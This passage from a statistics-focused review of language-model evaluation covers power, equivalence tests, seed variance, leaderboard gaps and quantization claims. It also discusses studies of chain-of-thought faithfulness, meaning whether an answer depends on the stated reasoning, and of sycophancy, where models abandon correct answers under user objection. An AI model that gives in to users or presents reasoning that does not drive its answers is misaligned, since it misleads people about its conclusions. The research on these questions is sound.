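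Studies differ in which responses they analyze. Pan and Pan examined 18 papers and found that some analyses used only correct answers, some used only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and others used only cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The resulting faithfulness scores describe different sets of responses.

Their own test used arithmetic problems in which later values depend on earlier ones. Each model solved the original problem and, separately, a version in which they had overwritten one intermediate value. A response was compliant if the answer to the edited problem matched the recalculated result. The selection gap is the compliance rate among problems whose original version the model solved, minus the rate among all problems:

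selection gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here A is 1 if the model complied and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when compliance and correctness tend to occur together. The formula requires no assumptions about how the model works.

GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original problems and complied on 299 of those, or 58.1%. It complied on 507 of all 1,000 problems, or 50.7%, so the gap is 7.4 percentage points. This gap equals the share of wrong answers (48.5%) multiplied by the difference in compliance between correctly and incorrectly answered problems (15.2 points). The gap is therefore always zero for a model that makes no mistakes, so a zero gap from such a model is not evidence about faithfulness.

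| Model | Pilot gap (n = 100) | Final n | Final gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +8.8 | 1,000 | +7.4 | +4.3 to +10.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.8 | 300 | +6.0 | +0.2 to +11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | none reported | 200 | +2.4 | −2.6 to +7.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | +1.6 | 100 | +1.6 | −3.4 to +6.6 |

The pilot interval for GLM-5.3 ran from −1.5 to +19.1, so its early result was less significant than Asjad's type-prefix effects, whose intervals excluded zero from the start. But the z-value for GLM-5.3 rose from about 1.7 in the pilot to 4.7 in the full run, roughly as expected for a real effect. For Asjad's new functions, z fell from about 2.4 to 1.6 as the number of functions increased from 12 to 20, whereas a constant effect of +0.031 would have raised it to about 3.1.

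Pan and Pan estimated that the pilot had 25% power and that GLM-5.3 would need about 400 problems for 80% power. Both figures assume that the pilot estimate equals the true effect. This worked for GLM-5.3 because its pilot estimate happened to be nearly right. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same method gave a requirement of about 1,800 problems, but 300 were enough for significance because the effect estimate rose.

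The Flash result is fragile, however. Its p-value is 0.046, and it depends on counting missing or unreadable answers as non-compliant. Leaving them out lowers the gap from 6.0 to 5.2 points, which would probably not be significant. The results for the other two models are inconclusive, since both intervals include zero as well as a gap of 6 points. A pooled test across the four models shows an association between correctness and compliance. Without GLM-5.3, the evidence for it is much weaker but still significant (p = 0.025).

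#### What the gap measures

The selection gap measures how much a faithfulness score rises when researchers discard wrong answers, not how faithful a model is. A model could have low compliance and no gap, or high compliance and a large gap.

Part of the gap reflects difficulty, because models do better on both versions of an easy problem. In the GLM-5.3 data, differences between problems with more and fewer editable operations account for 43% of the gap (interval 27% to 69%). Pan and Pan describe this as an association rather than a causal share, and do not explain the rest.

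Compliance also may not measure faithfulness. The model solves the edited problem from scratch, so compliance is accuracy on that problem, and nobody alters the reasoning that led to the original answer. Accuracy on two nearly identical problems is probably related. Arithmetic ability cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Qwen 3.8 Max solved all 20 of its original problems but complied on only 12 of the edited ones. The selection gap is well established for GLM-5.3 on this task, but its relevance to ordinary written reasoning is less certain.

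### The importance of single steps

Du and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on a single reasoning step, without editing any text. They stopped the model's reasoning just before and just after a step, had the model continue 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step that uncovered a sign error raised this rate from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step, in which the model also wrote that it might have made an error, did not change the rate.

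With 50 continuations from each point, the minimum detectable effect can be as large as 28 percentage points. Detecting a step that shifts the answer by 10 percentage points with 80% power would take about 392 continuations from each point. A non-significant result for a single step is therefore weak evidence that the step doesn't matter.

The significant results were unreliable too, because testing the hundreds of steps that one response can contain leads to the winner's curse. Du and colleagues randomly split the continuations into halves, selected the steps that looked important in one half and measured their effects again in the other. Depending on the model and the outcome, the effects shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size, and only 51% to 69% kept the same sign.

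They solved this by combining neighboring steps. If the chance of reaching the answer stays level for 25 steps, those steps together provide 1,250 continuations, enough to detect a lasting jump of 10 points. The effects they found this way kept 93% to 98% of their size in the other half of the data.

They then applied the method to a hint test in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged 100 moral dilemmas. At least one step changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points in 58% of responses without a hint, compared with 15% of responses with one. In the hinted example they show, the model was almost certain to give its final answer from the first step onward.

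That null result is informative, but a step can have no measured importance and still be logically necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression, where one step works out part of the expression and the final answer requires it. If the model is good enough to reach the right answer from any point, it would have produced an equivalent step anyway, so the measured importance of that step is zero.

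### Corrupted reasoning on 1,000 problems

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models math problems with worked solutions, corrupted one third of each solution, and asked for the answers. The corruptions included swapping plus and minus signs and raising numbers by one. In the largest run, Qwen 2.5-7B got 60.6% of 1,000 grade-school problems right with the intact solutions.

| Corrupted part | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
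|---|---|---|
| Early steps | +0.6 | −1.3 to +2.4 |
| Middle steps | −8.3 | −10.6 to −6.0 |
| Final steps | −59.5 | −62.5 to −56.5 |

This is a much stronger null result than Asjad's. The 90% interval for the early steps runs from about −1 to +2 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. The drops for the middle and final steps are positive controls because they show that this kind of corruption can lower accuracy. The model also needed the solutions, since it solved only 10 of 100 sampled problems from the question alone.

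The result supports the narrow claim that errors in the early steps barely change this model's average accuracy when it reads a complete solution of this kind. For several reasons, this does not establish that early reasoning steps play no part in producing the answer.

#### Averages and single answers

The width of the interval implies that roughly 85 to 90 of the 1,000 answers switched between right and wrong when Garcia corrupted the early steps, with slightly more becoming right than wrong. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation should explain few if any of these switches. Other answers may have changed from one wrong number to another, which would not affect accuracy. Faithfulness concerns whether an answer depends on the reasoning, so these changes matter even if they cancel out in the overall accuracy.

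#### The answer line

The solutions ended with a line stating the answer, which the model could copy. Garcia tested this by varying the reasoning and the answer line separately for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-3B. The smaller model got 95% of 300 problems right when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, and 40% when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong. When Garcia removed the answer line, the loss in accuracy from corrupting the final steps fell from 76 points to 4.

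Early steps can matter a great deal in solutions without an answer line. Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose early steps define the quantities that later steps use. Corrupting those early steps lowered the score of another small model, Phi-3-mini, by 77 points, while corrupting the final steps lowered it by a non-significant 10. These problems differ from the grade-school ones in other ways, so the missing answer line may not be the only reason the early steps mattered so much.

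Even with the answer line removed from the grade-school solutions, corrupting the early steps still changed Qwen 2.5-3B's score by only −1.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.3. One likely reason is that the later steps, which Garcia left unchanged, still contained the correct intermediate results. Du and colleagues raise this problem with methods that mask or replace text, because the rest of the reasoning can restore what the edit removed.

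Removing the line can also disrupt the model in unintended ways. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. A more neutral sentence still lowered its accuracy on 300 problems from 61% to 27%. Corrupting the final steps then raised accuracy by 12 points, perhaps because the corruption removed the distracting sentence.

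#### Reading and writing

In these experiments the model read a finished solution, but most questions about faithfulness concern reasoning that a model writes itself. Garcia also had Qwen 2.5-7B write its own solutions to 200 problems and interrupted it after each step to ask for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after three and 49% when it had finished. It therefore seems to have needed the steps when writing a solution, even though it could ignore errors in early steps when reading one.

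At least at the smaller size, the model is no less likely to repeat a wrong answer when it wrote the solution itself. Garcia attached a wrong final answer to each of 147 solutions that Qwen 2.5-3B had written correctly. The model repeated the wrong answer 69% of the time, about the same as for solutions it had not written (63%).

The null result for early steps comes from Qwen 2.5-7B, and larger models may behave differently. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, the 7B model repeated the wrong answer on 59 of 100 problems, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so on one. A model that works from the reasoning instead of copying the last line could be more sensitive to an early mistake, or better at noticing and correcting it.

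## Comparisons of models and prompts

Researchers who compare two prompts or two similar models often find a small difference and must then decide whether to call the two equal. In a 2026 audit of one benchmark, moving an instruction to a different place in the conversation produced three kinds of result: an effect, evidence of no effect, and an unresolved result.

### One instruction, three results

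Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up its answer when a user disagrees. The SycEval benchmark measures it by using scripted user objections and recording how often the model gives in. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether details of SycEval's prompts affect its results.

SycEval reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. But at the two mildest of its four levels of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 points across five combinations of model and task. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five.

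They also studied the instruction telling the model to keep its reply short. SycEval puts this instruction in the user's objection, and they moved it to the original question.

| Model and task | Questions | Change in caving (points) | p-value for a difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form answers | 191 | −5.1 | 0.0025 | Effect |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form answers | 196 | +0.7 | 0.49 | Equivalent within ±4.5 |
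| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 36 | −7.8 | 0.10 | Unresolved |

The equivalence test of Qwen3-4B's free-form result is a proper one because Gupta and colleagues fixed the 4.5-point margin beforehand. The result passed narrowly (p = 0.0415). That p-value implies an SE of about 2.2 points and a 90% interval from about −2.9 to +4.3. The 95% interval starts at about −3.6, which excludes a drop as large as Llama's.

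The apparently strong evidence for an effect of exactly zero (a Bayes factor, BF01, of 11.9) depends on a wide prior. A common default prior, which puts half its probability on effects larger than 22 points, would give about the same value. For a researcher who expected effects of around 5 points, the same data would give a BF01 of only about 2.4.

This null result also applies to only one kind of objection. When the objection named an answer, Qwen's rate was 4.8 points lower after the instruction was moved (p = 0.26). That difference is outside the margin, and whether there is a real effect remains unresolved.

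A length limit could also have hidden an effect. It cut off 21% of Qwen's replies in one condition and 38% in the other, presumably more after the move, when Qwen's replies were longer. A reply cut off before giving an answer counts as not caving. If Qwen would have caved as often in the unfinished replies as in the finished ones, the move would have raised caving from about 32% to 42%. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that uneven truncation explained the difference between the two models (p = 0.87). That makes a hidden effect less likely, but it doesn't test Qwen's own null result.

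The claim that the two models respond differently needs a direct test, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. On the 188 questions the models shared, the difference between their changes was 6.1 points (p = 0.0475), which is much weaker evidence than the contrast between the first two rows of the table suggests.

### A margin that widens as the sample shrinks

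The multiple-choice result seems to rest on three questions. Qwen never caved after the move, so every change was in the same direction. The main text and the full list of tests give a p-value of 0.10, though one appendix table gives 0.017. The test's usual approximation gives 0.10 when three questions change in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in four.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with an uncompressed version of the model and got −11.1 points (p = 0.0455). They take the larger estimate as a sign that compression did not cause the effect. But 11.1 points is four questions out of 36, so the two estimates differ by only about one question.

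*When a Shrinking Effect Estimate Means There Is No Effect* compares the −7.8 points with a bound of ±15.2 and says the bound is wide because there were few questions. The number of questions can't fully explain the width, because the paper judges another model on the same 36 questions against ±4.5. The ±15.2 looks like an exclusion bound, meaning the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. With caving at 7.8% before the move and zero after it, the standard error can be at most about 4.5 points, and 7.8 + 1.645 × 4.5 is 15.2.

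If so, the data would pass an equivalence test at that margin by construction. Like the bounds in Zhang and Yang's study of judge versions, passing would show only that larger changes are unlikely, not that the instruction's position is unimportant. Qwen caved on 5% of these replies without any format instruction, so a margin of 15 points would count a rise to 20% as no change. Gupta and colleagues rightly call the result unresolved.

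### Training gains that shrank

Many comparisons of reasoning models use even fewer questions. AIME'24, a popular benchmark taken from a 2024 American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Models choose their words partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points between seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks as small as AIME'24. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8 points.

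They then re-evaluated published models under one standard procedure with ten seeds. The models in the next table started from a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill and were trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows each model's gain over its starting model, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the reported spread across seeds.

| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | 95% interval | Gain on AIME'25 | 95% interval |
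|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −4.6 to +5.0 | −1.0 | −5.1 to +3.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | −3.0 to +8.2 | +0.4 | −4.3 to +5.1 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | −3.1 to +5.1 | +2.4 | −2.8 to +7.6 |
| Light-R1 | +0.7 | −4.2 to +5.6 | +2.0 | −2.3 to +6.3 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.5 to +10.5 | +1.7 | −3.4 to +6.8 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +3.2 to +13.4 | +8.0 | +3.8 to +12.2 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME. The new intervals exclude gains that large, so the original claim fails, but the training may still have added a few points. Light-R1's gain is also unresolved, while DeepScaleR's held up in both years.

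STILL-3 is harder to classify. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement, yet the interval for its gain on AIME'24 excludes zero. The gain was much smaller on AIME'25, so the AIME'24 result could be luck or could reflect training that suited the older problems.

One of their figures shows that the gains fall within the range of scores the starting model produced with different seeds, and they take this to suggest that the training did not help much. But this compares the average of many runs with the spread of single runs. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME'24 is less than two standard deviations of a single run but more than three standard errors of the difference between averages.

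Random variation between seeds probably doesn't explain why the Open-RS gains shrank. The original evaluation used 32 answers per problem, which should reduce the error from this variation to about one point. Differences in settings, software or the score assigned to the starting model are more likely causes.

#### New problems and new training runs

Running more seeds, like repeating answers in other ways, doesn't show how a model would do on new problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, which isn't in the table, on four years of the competition. Reinforcement learning raised its average score by 8.1 points on the 2022 problems, 5.4 on 2023, 10.6 on 2024 and 13.1 on 2025. These results agree with another of Hochlehnert and colleagues' findings, that reinforcement learning clearly improves base models, which have had no earlier training in reasoning or following instructions.

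Training involves random choices too, so repeating it can produce a better or worse model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model three times with the same recipe and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. A researcher who trained each version once could easily have mistaken this variation for an improvement.

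Small test sets also make scores noisier. *SD-Search* (2026) trained each model with five seeds. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets of more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a set of 125.

### Which leaderboard gaps are resolved?

Larger benchmarks have less noise, but the gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard are often tiny. As with the two prompts in the invented experiment, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. McNemar's test checks whether the two models split these questions more unevenly than chance would explain. A precise comparison takes far fewer questions when both models get nearly the same ones right, because the difference between their scores is less noisy.

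*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many questions a benchmark would need to detect the observed gap between two models' scores with 80% power. A pair is resolved if the benchmark has at least that many questions. Comparing five models on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard gave 40 pairs, of which 11 were unresolved: all 7 with gaps of 2 points or less, and 4 of the 10 with gaps between 2 and 5 points.

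Because the calculation uses the observed gap, a gap is "resolved" when its z-value is at least 2.8. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair this adds no information beyond the p-value. The threshold is stricter than ordinary significance, so a gap can be significant but unresolved. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points. The p-value is 0.049 by one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by another, and the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to resolve the gap.

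#### Unresolved is not equal

The HellaSwag data show that the two models are close, but can't firmly establish which is better. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the pair would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point.

Other unresolved pairs would not. Kotawala also examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, where 4 of the 9 neighboring pairs were unresolved. The third- and fourth-ranked models differ by 0.10 points, and the sixth and seventh by 0.08.

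The third and fourth models answer almost the same questions correctly (their scores have a correlation of 0.99). The standard error of their gap is therefore only about 0.06 points, and the true gap is very probably below a quarter of a point. The sixth and seventh models have a correlation of 0.49, and each does better in different subjects. The 95% interval for their gap, which allows for these differences, extends about 3 points on either side of zero. The data don't show which model is better in either pair, and the two observed gaps are almost the same, but only the third and fourth models have been shown to be practically equal.

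Clustering by subject can also leave a large gap unresolved. The fourth and fifth models differ by 6.6 points, which would take 432 independent questions to detect. But the gap comes mainly from certain subjects, and after correcting for this, Kotawala estimates that 13,621 questions are needed, more than the benchmark has. This correction raises the number of unresolved pairs from 4 to 6. It matters if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond these 14 subjects, and it is only approximate with so few subjects.

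#### A shortcut that halves the sample size

Researchers can easily underestimate how many questions a paired comparison needs. One shortcut is to take the sample size for comparing separate groups and multiply it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. If the starting figure includes the noise from only one model, the result is about half the number of questions needed, because the difference between the scores contains noise from both models.

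In Kotawala's example, the models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The shortcut gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028. A study with half the necessary questions has about 51% power instead of 80%. Kotawala doesn't establish how often published evaluations make this mistake.

Ignoring the pairing altogether has the opposite effect. For the 40 leaderboard pairs, the formula for separate samples typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

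### "Near-lossless" compressed models

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. They may call the compressed model "near-lossless" because its accuracy differs from the original's by less than a percentage point. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) treats such statements as equivalence claims and tests them with a margin of 2 percentage points.

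Accuracy can differ only slightly even when many individual answers change. Singh defines churn as the share of questions that switch between right and wrong. In 1,707 comparisons from public records, the median churn was 12%, while the median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

Churn also determines how many questions an equivalence test needs. Singh estimates that testing a typical compressed model requires 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 749 on GPQA, a harder science test with less churn.

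These figures give about 60% power, not the 80% Singh intends, because they are based on a margin of 2.49 SEs. That margin is correct for a one-sided test, but the two-sided test requires 2.93 SEs. The correct figures are about 3,000 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

#### Do the claims hold up?

Singh audited 16 equivalence claims from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors. None had a numerical margin stated in advance or came with the question-by-question results needed to repeat the comparison. Five included too little information for Singh to assess the sample size.

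Ten of the other 11 had used enough questions by Singh's calculation. The exception, the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. Even that result depends on the churn, which Singh had to estimate from other models. Correcting the power calculation would raise every requirement by 39%, so more of the claims might turn out to be based on too few questions.

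Singh does not say that any of the claims are false. But although there were enough questions to make an equivalence test worthwhile, the model might still have failed it. Outsiders can't check whether it would have passed without the individual results.

The public records allow such tests. Among 1,398 comparisons of older models compressed by volunteers, 4.9% passed the equivalence test, 26.5% showed a significant difference and 69.2% did neither. Among 309 comparisons of newer models from one company, the figures were 17.2%, 6.1% and 77.7%. For most of these models, the data neither support nor contradict the claim that compression is "near-lossless".

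Choosing between two compressed models can be even harder. Singh compressed the same models with GPTQ and another method, AWQ, calibrating both on each of five random samples of text. In 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. In one of these, the two methods' scores differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 math problems, although 17.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

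### Detectable differences inside the margin

The percentages for the public records add up to slightly more than 100 because 11 comparisons both showed a significant difference and passed the equivalence test. An English–Korean benchmark from 2026 has clearer examples of this outcome.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares models' accuracy on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight types of puzzle, the two versions used the same rules and settings, so any systematic difference in accuracy should come from the language. Each model answered 2,400 of these puzzles per language. Across the 12 models that scored well enough to compare, English accuracy ranged from 2.7 points below Korean to 5.0 points above it, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a preset margin of 10 points.

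For three puzzle types, each English puzzle also had a matching Korean version, giving 900 pairs. On these pairs, McNemar's test found significant differences between the languages for four of the 12 models, none larger than 4.8 points. Choi and colleagues describe these results as statistically distinguishable but practically equivalent. The evidence for the differences is modest, because the p-values range from 0.01 to 0.04 and none would remain significant after correction for testing 12 models.

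The full set of puzzles gives stronger evidence of a gap between English and Korean for two of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.3% and 53.5%. Both gaps are more than three standard errors from zero. A third model, EXAONE-4.0, scored 3.2 points higher in Korean on the matched puzzles but 0.7 points higher in English on the full set.

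The small gaps are unlikely to be due to an insensitive benchmark. On a separate cipher task that requires splitting Korean syllables into letters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 5.7%, compared with 74.3% on the English version. The two ciphers are not translations of each other, but the result shows that the benchmark can detect large differences.

Whether the smaller differences are practically equivalent depends on the margin. Choi and colleagues chose 10 points because they had used the same tolerance to sort puzzles into easy, medium and hard. That makes sense for deciding whether translation changes a puzzle's difficulty level, but it is wide for choosing a model to use in Korean. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solves about a tenth fewer puzzles in Korean than in English. Solar-100B scores 14.7% in English, so it could lose most of its correct answers without exceeding a 10-point margin. With a 5-point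 margin, all but two of the 12 models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B) would still pass, before any correction for multiple tests.
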